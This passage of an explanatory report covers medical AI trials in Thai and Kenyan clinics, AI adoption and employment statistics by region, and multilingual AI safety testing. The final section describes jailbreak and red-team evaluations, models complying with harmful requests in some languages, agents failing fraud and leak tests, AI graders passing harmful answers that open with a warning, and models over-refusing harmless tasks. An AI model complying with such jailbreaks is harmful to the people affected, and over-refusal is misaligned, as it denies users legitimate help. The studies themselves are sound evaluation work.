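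Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched nurses at 11 Thai clinics use a Google program that checks eye photographs for disease. Google had designed the program to reject poor photographs, since a guess from a blurred image could miss disease. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the program rejected more than a fifth of the images. Clinics told those patients to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse thought their eyes looked healthy. The program also needed the internet to process images. One nurse described a morning when patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic could screen only ten in the first two hours.

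Accuracy figures that cover only usable photographs leave out the extra referrals that can result from rejecting the others. Suppose the program in the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and specificity, screens 1,000 people, of whom 10% have the disease. If it grades every photograph, it refers 180 people, half of whom have the disease. If it rejects a fifth of the photographs, regardless of whether the person has the disease, and the clinic also refers everyone whose photograph was rejected, referrals rise by 164 to 344. Only 92 of those people, or 27%, have the disease, two more than when every photograph was graded.

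During the study, the researchers changed the rule so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding whether the patient had to travel. The change didn't require a better program, and it reduced unnecessary journeys and missed work, according to Beede (2020) in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

The program was accurate in Thailand. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, tested it on 7,651 patients in the national screening programme between 2018 and 2020. It correctly judged whether patients had sight-threatening disease 94.7% of the time, about as often as retina specialists, and 79% of its positive results were correct. But a Thai clinic with a dark room and a fast internet connection could have had a much better experience with the program than one without them. According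 to HIT Consultant, Google has since licensed the program to partners in India and Thailand, after it had supported more than 600,000 screenings.

### An AI assistant in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship. In 2025 Penda tested AI Consult, an assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. Green meant no concerns, yellow meant optional advice, and red opened a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

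*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI assistant over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. When Penda, which runs the clinics, telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference was not statistically significant.

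How Penda introduced the assistant seems to have mattered. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The new version ran automatically, and staff spent months adjusting when it interrupted. For example, they found alerts were less useful after a clinician had explained the next steps to the patient.

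After an initial period, Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the assistant, and the reduction in errors grew. But Penda had also been fixing the software during that period, and clinicians had gained practice, so encouragement may not explain all of the improvement. A clinic that turned the assistant on without encouraging its use might see a smaller effect. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which is another reason to look for independent evidence.

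*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Penda's 16 clinics. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI assistant, and the main analysis covered 9,347 patients. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the notes were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate if the clinician had used AI.

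Patients' health did not clearly improve. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the researchers estimated that the assistant lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, treated 23% of the AI patients but only 9% of the others. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw comparison would make the assistant look worse than it was.

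The adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but even a small one would be worthwhile because the program cost only about four cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents per patient.

Agweyu and colleagues found little variation between clinics, and 14 of the 16 clinic estimates favoured the assistant. But there were only 196 failures, or about 12 per clinic, so their interval for the variation is wide. It runs from almost none to enough for a fairly typical clinic's odds ratio to be about double or half the average. The clinics also share an owner, a records system and regular audits of care, so even a precise result would be weak evidence about a rural public clinic.

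### Care after the alert

In 2020, US and European rules for approving medical AI focused on accuracy and did not explicitly require better patient outcomes, as MIT Technology Review pointed out in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. An accurate alert helps a patient only if staff would otherwise have missed the problem and can act on it.

Epic's original alert often failed to meet the first condition. At Michigan, only 7% of patients with sepsis both triggered the alert and had not received antibiotics in time. Doctors had already acted for most of the other patients it flagged correctly.

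In Nairobi, much of the difficulty came after the AI issued an alert. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only about 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. Across both trial groups, with and without AI, staff tested only about 5% of the patients they had identified as at risk of diabetes, and only about a fifth of patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure started treatment. Some of those who did not start treatment may have needed a second blood pressure reading first, but more diagnoses alone would not have helped the others.

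Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinician who says that, without the assistant, she would have sent an infant home. Instead she heard a sign of a heart defect and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the defect and prescribed medication. The alert would have helped much less in a town with no heart specialist.

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the assistant might help more in clinics with lower standards of care, where there are more errors to prevent. That is plausible, but such clinics may also have less treatment to offer. If a program screens *N* patients, the number of additional people who get treatment is

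$$T=N\pi s\,m\,a$$

where *m* is the share of correctly flagged patients whom staff would otherwise have missed, and *a* is the share of those who then get treatment. Take the program with 90% sensitivity and 1,000 patients, of whom 10% have the disease. It correctly flags 90 people anywhere.

| | Well-equipped hospital | Rural clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 90 | 90 |
| Staff would have missed | 20% | 70% |
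| New cases found | 18 | 63 |
| Share who get treatment | 90% | 20% |
| Additional people treated | 16 | 13 |

The program finds more than three times as many new cases at the rural clinic as at the hospital, but slightly fewer people benefit. If the clinic could treat half of its new cases, 32 people would benefit, twice as many as at the hospital. Without that increase in treatment, a more accurate program could add very little, since the clinic would treat only 14 people even with perfect sensitivity.

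A clinic can find out which problem it has before relying on a program. To measure the program's accuracy for local patients with local equipment, it can run the program for a few weeks without using the results in patient care and compare them with specialists' diagnoses. If the accuracy is poor, the clinic can repeat some tests under better conditions, such as photographing the same eyes in a darker room, to see how much of the problem comes from the equipment. It can also follow the patients the program flags to see how many were new cases and how many of those got treatment.

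## AI use and employment across countries and regions

Places differ in how much people use AI, how many jobs it could change, and how employment has changed since it arrived. Economists use *exposure* to mean the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or assist. Exposure is a forecast, though people often mistake it for a measured effect. A highly exposed job may survive for decades, and a city where most people use chatbots may have lost no jobs to them.

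### Use by country

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who use generative AI, meaning programs such as chatbots that produce text or images. Its latest estimates, for April to June 2026, are 18.8% worldwide, 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% in Singapore, 40.6% in South Korea, 33.0% in the United States and 13.4% in Thailand. These figures come from news reports by RYT9 (2026) in Thailand and 凤凰网 in China (*微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026).

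Microsoft also compares the "Global North", roughly the richer countries, with the "Global South". The table adds figures for 2025 from Microsoft (2026) and for early 2026 from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

| Period | North | South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| July–December 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
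| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) cites Microsoft's finding that use grew twice as fast in the North in late 2025. That finding compares a rise of 1.8 percentage points in the North with a rise of 1.0 in the South. Relative to its starting level, use grew by about 8% in both.

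Although a smaller share of working-age people use AI in the South, about two-thirds of the world's AI users live there. This estimate follows from the world rate of 18.8%, which implies that about four-fifths of working-age people live in the South.

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates AI use from anonymous records of activity on Microsoft's own products, then adjusts for how many people have computers and how many use phones instead. In a country where most people go online only by phone, the result depends heavily on that adjustment, so the figures are probably least reliable for poor countries. The method also counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who works with one all day.

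In surveys, about 23% of formal firms in India say they use some form of AI, compared with 43% in the United States, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. The gap is wider for advanced uses. These figures leave out informal businesses, which employ much of India's workforce.

### American counties and states

AI use varies widely within the United States. In *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that 32.9% of working-age people use AI in metropolitan counties, 21.8% in counties with small towns and 16.2% in rural counties. The rural figure equals the latest average for the Global South.

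Age seems to matter a great deal to how much people use AI. People in the counties with the largest share of 18- to 24-year-olds use it at more than three times the rate of people in the counties with the smallest share, and most of the top 15 counties are near a college or university. Use is also higher where more people work in professional services, information, finance or health care, and lower where more people work in manufacturing, farming, construction or mining.

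Microsoft has too little data on most small counties, so its model estimates their AI use partly from neighbouring counties, the state, the age of the population and how urban the county is. For Harding County, New Mexico, which has 635 people, the estimate comes almost entirely from these other sources. Because the model assumes that the county resembles other rural counties, a low figure there is not separate evidence that rural people use AI less. The urban–rural gap is probably real, since surveys also find one, but nobody has an independent count of AI users by county to check its size.

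Anthropic's Economic Index, which is based on how people use its chatbot, Claude, shows larger differences. *AI seems everywhere, but regional readiness is uneven*, from the think tank Brookings, reports that use in Washington, D.C., in September 2025 was 3.82 times what the city's population would predict. It gives Mississippi's figure as 0.21, which probably means about a fifth of the predicted use.

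Anthropic's index doesn't count use of chatbots other than Claude. It also measures the amount of use rather than the number of users, so a few heavy users can raise the figure for a small place. Washington's figure may include use by many commuters who live in Maryland or Virginia. Microsoft's estimates cover all the major chatbots and are a better guide to how many people use AI, while Anthropic's index may be better for seeing where people use it intensively.

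### Purpose and language

Daepp and Slaughter sampled up to 250 regular users of Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot in each of 227 countries and territories, and used a language model to sort 686,722 of their conversations from April to September 2024 by purpose. Schoolwork was the most common purpose in most countries. It was more common in poorer countries (its correlation with the logarithm of income per person was −0.64), while leisure was more common in richer ones (+0.69).

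This may reflect who uses chatbots in poor countries rather than a greater interest in studying with AI. Where few people use a chatbot, most of those who do may be students, and the pattern could change as other people start. The study covers only regular users of one chatbot, and its data are more than two years old. Because it sampled about the same number of people in each country, it can't show how common AI use was.

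Language affects both how many people use AI and how they use it. Even after adjusting for income and internet access, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little online text for models to learn from. Daepp and Slaughter put the shortfall at 20%, so a country with a predicted rate of 10% would have about 8%. In their own data, Asian and African users wrote in English far more often than their countries' languages would suggest, especially where models handled the local language badly.

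Gaps in how well AI performs in different languages can close faster than gaps in electricity or income. Microsoft credits better performance in Asian languages for part of the recent growth in AI use in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, where use rose from 22.5% to 24.7% in one quarter. This explanation is plausible, though other things also changed in those countries.

### Exposure in richer and poorer countries

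The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) considers what AI could do for developing economies. According to Roy, in *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*, its main estimates of exposure are:

| Countries | Jobs AI might automate | Jobs AI might make more productive |
|---|---|---|
| High-income | 14.2% | Over 18% |
| Low- and middle-income | 4.5% | Over 16% |

Poorer countries seem to have much less to lose from AI than rich countries, and nearly as much to gain. In rich countries, AI might improve about 1.3 jobs for each one it might automate, compared with about 3.6 elsewhere. The most likely reason is that fewer people in poorer countries do the kind of office work that AI can take over completely. But these estimates cover only jobs that exist now. Poorer countries could also lose jobs they were hoping to attract if companies in rich countries used AI to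 replace the customer service they now buy from abroad.

According to the World Bank, how much a country can gain from AI depends on reliable infrastructure, good education, strong institutions and data in local languages. Developing countries often lack these. In sub-Saharan Africa, about 900 million people are offline. Suppose AI could improve 16% of jobs in a poor country and 18% in a rich one, but only 40% of those workers in the poor country have the electricity, internet connection and skills to use it, compared with 95% in the rich one. The gains would then reach about 6% of jobs in the poor country and 17% in the rich one. Partly for this reason, the World Bank recommends cheap tools that work by text message or voice call.

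AI has spread quickly. The World Bank estimates that steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet about 20, whereas middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But low-income countries, the poorest group, accounted for less than 1% of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024, according to research that Daepp and Slaughter cite.

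### Why the American forecast reversed

In 2019 Brookings expected automation to affect rural America most, but by 2025 it expected the greatest exposure in large cities. AEI's *AI and American Dynamism* (2025) compares the two forecasts. For the earlier one, Brookings used trends from 1980 to 2016 to estimate the effects on 800 occupations up to 2030, and concluded that routine work, physical and mental, was most at risk. The later forecast dealt with generative AI, which is good at the non-routine mental work that people do in offices.

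Forecasts of this kind usually combine two sets of numbers:

$$E_r=\sum_o s_{ro}\,e_o$$

Here *s* is the share of region *r*'s jobs that are in occupation *o*, and *e* is the share of that occupation's tasks that the technology could do. Values for *s* can come from employment statistics, while *e* is a judgement about the technology. In the example below, *e* changed while the jobs in each place stayed the same.

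| | Small town | Large city |
|---|---|---|
| Routine jobs | 40% | 20% |
| Non-routine office jobs | 10% | 40% |
| Other jobs | 50% | 40% |
| Exposure if machines can do 70% of routine jobs' tasks and 10% of the rest | 34% | 22% |
| Exposure if machines can do 60% of office jobs' tasks and 20% of the rest | 24% | 36% |

The ranking could reverse again if robots become much better at physical work. A region that planned its training programmes around either forecast would be relying mostly on a guess about what machines will be able to do.

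Brookings also began to write about "exposure" instead of "risk", since AI may help the people whose tasks it can do. AEI shows that little can be predicted from exposure alone. Low exposure could be good for regions that lost factory jobs to earlier machines, or it could leave them further behind cities where people learn to work with AI. Specialist jobs are highly concentrated for now. Brookings found that 30 metropolitan areas had two-thirds of all American job advertisements related to AI.

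### Employment in American commuting zones

Two studies have measured how employment changed where AI spread fastest. Both divide the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most residents also work.

| | Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* | Huang (2024), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* |
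|---|---|---|
| Period | 2000–2020 | 2010–2021 |
| Measure of AI | Growth in 19 computing and data occupations | Share of firms using five AI technologies, by industry |
| Change in employment rate for each standard deviation more AI | −1.0 point | −0.98 points |
| Who lost most | Production workers and people without degrees | Manufacturing, low-skill services and middle-skill workers |

In Huang's study, the employment rate fell by 1.25 percentage points more in a zone at the 75th percentile for AI than in one at the 25th. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found gains for workers in the best-paid occupations.

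A simple comparison of zones would be misleading, because a booming city hires more people and also adopts more AI. Both studies therefore predict each zone's AI adoption from the industries it had long before:

$$\hat A_r=\sum_i s_{ri}\,g_i$$

In this formula, *s* is the share of zone *r*'s workers who were in industry *i* in an earlier year, and *g* is how much that industry later adopted AI elsewhere. Economists call this a *shift-share* method. Bonfiglioli and colleagues use local industry shares from 1980 and nationwide adoption. Huang uses local shares from 1990 and adoption in Europe, so that a boom in one American industry can't distort the prediction.

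Bonfiglioli and colleagues' method gives an estimate nearly seven times as large as a simple comparison does. They had expected a larger estimate, but a difference this big means that the finding depends on whether the industries that adopted AI had other troubles at the same time. Both studies adjust for industrial robots and Chinese imports, and in neither did later AI adoption predict changes in employment in earlier decades. These checks make the result more credible but do not rule out another cause.

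Bonfiglioli and colleagues' estimate implies about two fewer jobs for each additional AI-related job, which is believable. The 19 occupations they count as AI-related include network administrators and computer support staff, who may have little to do with AI, but a one-standard-deviation increase had about the same effect when they counted only data scientists.

Huang's estimate is harder to believe. Its size implies that one standard deviation of AI exposure equals a difference of only about 0.13 percentage points in the share of firms using a typical AI technology. Across the five technologies, that is at most about 0.65% of firms, which assumes no firm used more than one. Employment fell by almost 1% of the working-age population, so the loss would exceed the entire workforce of these additional AI-using firms unless they were much bigger than average. Firms that adopt AI probably are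 bigger, and they may take business from local rivals, but the measure may also reflect other changes in the same industries. The result was also no longer statistically significant when Huang left out the eight most exposed zones and based the prediction on local industries in 1995.

### Why local comparisons don't give the national effect

It would be wrong to add up these local losses to get the number of jobs that AI has cost the United States. Both studies estimate something like

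$$\Delta e_r=a+\beta A_r+\varepsilon_r$$

where Δ*e* is the change in a zone's employment rate, *A* is its AI adoption and *β* is the effect the studies report. The term *a* absorbs everything that changed employment equally in all zones, including anything AI did everywhere. If AI makes software cheaper for every firm in the country, for instance, the resulting jobs are part of *a*.

Suppose one zone adopts one unit of AI, another adopts none, and *β* is −1.

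| AI's effect on employment in every zone | Zone with AI | Zone without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 points | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −2 points | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The comparison gives −1 in every row, even though employment rises in both zones in the first row and falls in both in the last. Workers and businesses can also move between zones. If a firm in one zone loses customers to a firm in another, the comparison includes both the loss and the gain, although the country as a whole has lost nothing. Economists can estimate a national effect from local ones, as Acemoglu and Restrepo did for industrial robots, but they need a model of how the zones trade with each other, and the estimate depends on that model.

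The same reasoning helps explain why studies of individual firms can find more positive effects. Huang cites research by Babina and colleagues in which American companies that invested in AI grew faster and hired more people. Those companies could have grown partly at the expense of others nearby.

These studies also provide little evidence about chatbots, because both sets of data end before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Huang notes that the paper does not focus on generative AI. The technologies it covers include voice recognition and driverless warehouse vehicles. The workers who lost most in the two studies were mainly in production, manufacturing and low-skill services, whereas office workers in large cities are the most exposed in the 2025 Brookings forecast.

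### Young workers in the United States, France and Canada

Most evidence since AI chatbots came into wide use concerns young people, who have less experience and are more often looking for a first job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed American jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth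 hiring decline* (November 2026).

The American and French results may describe much the same thing. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees hires 20 people aged 22 each year and keeps them, so that it has 80 employees aged 22 to 25. If it starts hiring 16 a year, then after four years it has 64, or 20% fewer. Its total headcount is only 1.6% lower, and would not change at all if the firm also hired 16 more experienced people. A researcher who measured only total headcount could easily miss the large fall in young people's employment.

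Employment law might also matter. French firms find it hard to dismiss permanent staff, so an employer unsure what AI will be able to do in two years has good reason to offer a temporary contract or to wait. Permanent hiring could then fall before the amount of work does. American firms can dismiss people more easily, which should make existing jobs there more vulnerable. But the Stanford researchers found no widespread displacement there either, so French law isn't needed to explain why headcount held up in France.

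The Canadian finding is a more serious challenge because youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a cause that affected all young workers, such as a weak economy. Looking only at exposed jobs would have made AI seem responsible for the whole decline. The American and French studies avoid this mistake by comparing more exposed workers or occupations with less exposed ones. But this comparison isolates the effect of AI only if nothing else affected exposed jobs more than other jobs. Central banks in all three places were raising interest rates when ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies, whose jobs are among the most exposed, may have cut hiring for that reason.

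The lack of broad evidence for a substantial cut in Canadian employment does not rule out a small cut, or one confined to a few occupations. Canada also has far fewer workers than the United States, so a Canadian survey might miss a gap that would be visible in American data. An effect could also appear later in Canada than elsewhere if employment in exposed jobs changes only after firms reorganise their work.

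Differences in how many people use AI don't easily explain the employment results. Microsoft put AI use in France at 47.8% in early 2026, well above the American figure, so France should show the larger effect if jobs disappeared wherever people used AI most. Whether it does is unclear, because a gap in employment can't be compared directly with a fall in permanent hiring. Researchers would first have to measure the same thing in all three countries, such as the monthly number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed in each occupation, using the same list of exposed jobs and the same starting date.

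## AI safety tests in different languages and countries

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves dangerously or fails, for instance by helping someone commit a crime. Most of this testing is in English. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of nearly 300 AI safety publications, over 90% of which ignored other languages. But a model that passes in English can be much less safe in another language, though some models do worst in English.

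### Joint tests by government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It has run three joint testing exercises. Singapore led the second, in February 2025, according to the UK's AI Security Institute.

In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested the language models Mistral Large and Gemma 2 with up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). People judged whether each answer was safe and relevant.

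Averaged across languages, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but all results were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of them. On privacy, however, one model scored 8 points lower in English than in its best language, and the other scored 14 points lower. In Swahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 points in a single category, so the risk to Swahili speakers depended heavily on which model they used.

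When the models refused a request, they usually gave a reason or suggested a legal alternative in every language, but the quality of this help varied more. One model advised an English speaker to avoid a neighbour who was making unlicensed guns and to tell the authorities, but advised a Farsi speaker to talk to the neighbour. Of 496 answers in Farsi, 21 were unacceptable even though the English version was fine.

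Some tests also measured a different language from the one intended. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and most of the rest in Mandarin. The results come from a single run in each language, most languages had few annotators, and both models are now well out of date.

The third exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, tested two agents in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language that involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information. One agent passed 33 to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14 to 35%. The first agent did better in English than in the other languages, but the second did not.

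These low rates partly reflect incompetence, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not complete it. In English, agents failed about 30% of harmless tasks for these reasons. Translation caused further failures, for example when a name changed in the task but not in the tool the agent had to use. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

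### Cultural bias in nine Asian countries

In November 2024, Singapore's digital regulator (IMDA) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence invited 54 experts on language and culture from nine Asian countries to look for biased answers from four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The experts wrote as ordinary users would, without trying to trick the models, and flagged answers they considered biased. Annotators then checked the flagged answers.

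One participant asked a model for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. A grader who didn't know Singapore's ethnic stereotypes could easily have passed this answer.

Annotators confirmed bias in 49.2% of the flagged answers in English and 67.2% of those in regional languages, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). These figures don't show how often the models gave biased answers, because they leave out unflagged answers. IMDA-affiliated staff graded the English answers, while an annotator from each country graded the regional ones. The local annotators may have recognised more stereotypes or awarded points to participants more generously. IMDA treats the results as indicative and notes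 that participants' language skills influenced them.

Singapore held another challenge in 2026, in which experts from 14 countries tested AI applications. An IMDA official said in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* that safeguards which look robust in English can fail in other languages.

### Models that do worst in English

Some studies from 2026 found that models were much safer in English than in other languages. In *LSR* (2026), models refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35 to 55% in four West African languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English and 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts (9.3%) in five other languages. The second test was small, so the true English rate could plausibly be as high as about 4%. It also relied on machine translation and a small automated grader, so some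 of the 35 may be errors.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran a much larger test, with 1.9 million answers in ten languages from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. They tested 61 combinations of model and settings, and 22 of these had their highest failure rate in English. Grok models, for example, gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The 22 combinations represent only about six or seven separate models, since the researchers tested most models at four settings, but they are enough to show that English is not always the safest language.

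A model can also seem safe because it has not understood the question. Zhang and colleagues found that only about 2% of Grok's answers showed incomprehension, too few to explain the result. Incomprehension may matter more for smaller models. Among 27 models developed for particular local markets, Choi and colleagues found that those with fewer harmful answers tended to give many more irrelevant or incoherent ones (a correlation of −0.81). A model that seems safe for this reason could become more dangerous as its command of the language improves.

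To separate the possible causes of a failure, Zhang and colleagues used a method from educational testing called item response theory. They modelled the probability that model *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language *L* as

$$P(\text{safe})=\sigma\big(\alpha_i[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\big)$$

Here *θ* is the model's general safety and *δ* is how much that safety changes in the given language. *β* is the prompt's difficulty in English, *γ* is the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt, and *τ* is any extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The function *σ* turns the result into a probability, and *α* is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. If *α* is 1 and a model's safety exceeds a prompt's difficulty by 3 in English, the model responds safely 95% of the time. If the only change in Thai is that *τ* is 2, the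 rate falls to 73%.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, although a few severe mistranslations produced some of the largest gaps. High values of *τ* were most common for physical harms, such as theft and weapons, and in languages with little online text. A reassuring average over all prompts could therefore hide a weakness in a particularly dangerous category.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in languages where it often fails to refuse, so the cause may lie in how the model acts on that distinction. If this holds for larger models, developers might be able to fix much of the problem without first making the model better at the language. They would also need to check that the fix didn't make the model refuse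 ordinary questions, a problem that *IndicSafe* (2026) found in several South Asian languages.

### What translated tests miss

Translating an English test is the easiest way to test a model in Korean, but the translated test can miss harms specific to South Korea. For example, many tenants there pay a large deposit called *jeonse*, and criminals run scams to steal it. Translated questions about American rental fraud would not show whether a model helps with these scams. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers 60 languages, found that locally adapted prompts exposed failures that translated ones had missed. Requests that combine several harmful elements can also change meaning in translation, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

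Choi and colleagues instead built separate tests for ten countries. Two native speakers from each country chose the final prompts. Some prompts ask for help with local crimes. Others are innocent requests that contain a cultural mistake, such as a plan to give chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where people associate them with death. Models that resisted harmful requests well were not always good at noticing these mistakes, so a single safety score would hide the difference.

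Results from local tests are hard to compare. If a model fails more often on the Korean test than on the Spanish one, it may be less safe in Korean, or the Korean prompts may be harder. A translated test makes comparison easier but covers fewer of the harms that people in each country face. Choi and colleagues compromise by testing 25 types of harm in every country and another 25 specific to each one, though the shared types are also worded locally.

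The right response to a test prompt can depend on local law, even when the prompt is translated perfectly. One prompt in the joint exercise was meant to test whether models would help someone infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, which made the request harmless there. In Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death, the same request could still violate copyright.

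Laws against blasphemy or insulting a monarch are harder to handle. A model that refuses to criticise a king may keep a user out of prison, but it also helps enforce censorship. Choi and colleagues partly avoid this dilemma by testing whether the model identifies the legal risk, which evaluators can measure without deciding whether the law is just.

### How automated grading compares with people's judgements

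Large tests produce too many answers for people to read, so evaluators usually have another AI model grade them. The table shows how often these graders disagreed with people. It includes *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of whether models agree to write misinformation.

| Study | What the AI graded | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers in ten languages | 3–7% |
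| Vij and colleagues | Answers in ten languages | 5% or less in four languages, 7–19% in six |
| *To Lie or Not to Lie?* | Whether models wrote misinformation | Usually under 15%, but higher in Igbo |
| Choi and colleagues | Responses to cultural mistakes | 12% |
| Choi and colleagues | Responses to harmful local requests | 17% |
| Seah and colleagues | Actions of AI agents | 15–41%, depending on language and grader |

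In the multilingual exercise, disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). Japanese and Mandarin are among the best-documented languages, so a shortage of text can't be the only cause. Jailbreaking prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where they were tested, while privacy prompts caused the most in English. The Cantonese and Farsi tests left out jailbreaking, which probably made their graders look better.

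The grader's most common mistake was accepting answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful details anyway. It also missed Farsi refusals that came later in the answer. Farsi speakers may find a blunt refusal rude, so the models often gave their reasons before refusing. The grader also accepted an English ballad about a man called Caleb who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected a Farsi version in which he had an Afghan name.

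A grader that misses more failures in one language than in another can hide a real difference in safety. Suppose a model fails 5% of tests in English and 10% in Swahili. If the grader catches 90% of the English failures but only 45% of the Swahili ones, and raises no false alarms, the measured failure rate is 4.5% in both, so the model looks equally safe in both languages even though it fails twice as often in Swahili.

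The accuracy of AI graders seems to vary a lot between languages in some cases. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) tested a small model as a grader of answers in general and found that it was right 83.5% of the time in Hindi and 66.0% in Swahili. Larger graders are probably better, but evaluators often don't check how reliable a grader is in each language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes studies that inferred a grader's reliability from English results or reported one figure for several languages together.

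*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to compare automated grades with people's judgements on a representative sample. For a multilingual test, this should mean a sample in each language that is large enough to estimate how many failures the automated grader misses in that language.

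The people grading the answers also need to know the language. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers for Chinese, Thai and Bengali but used Google Translate for the other languages, which could hide subtle problems from the graders. People can also disagree about borderline answers, so some of the disagreement in the table is not due to the AI.

### When one failure rate covers every language

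Even with perfect grading, a single failure rate for all users can mislead. Suppose a model fails 1% of tests in a language with 95% of its traffic and 10% in a language with the other 5%. The pooled rate is

$$0.95\times1\%+0.05\times10\%=1.45\%$$

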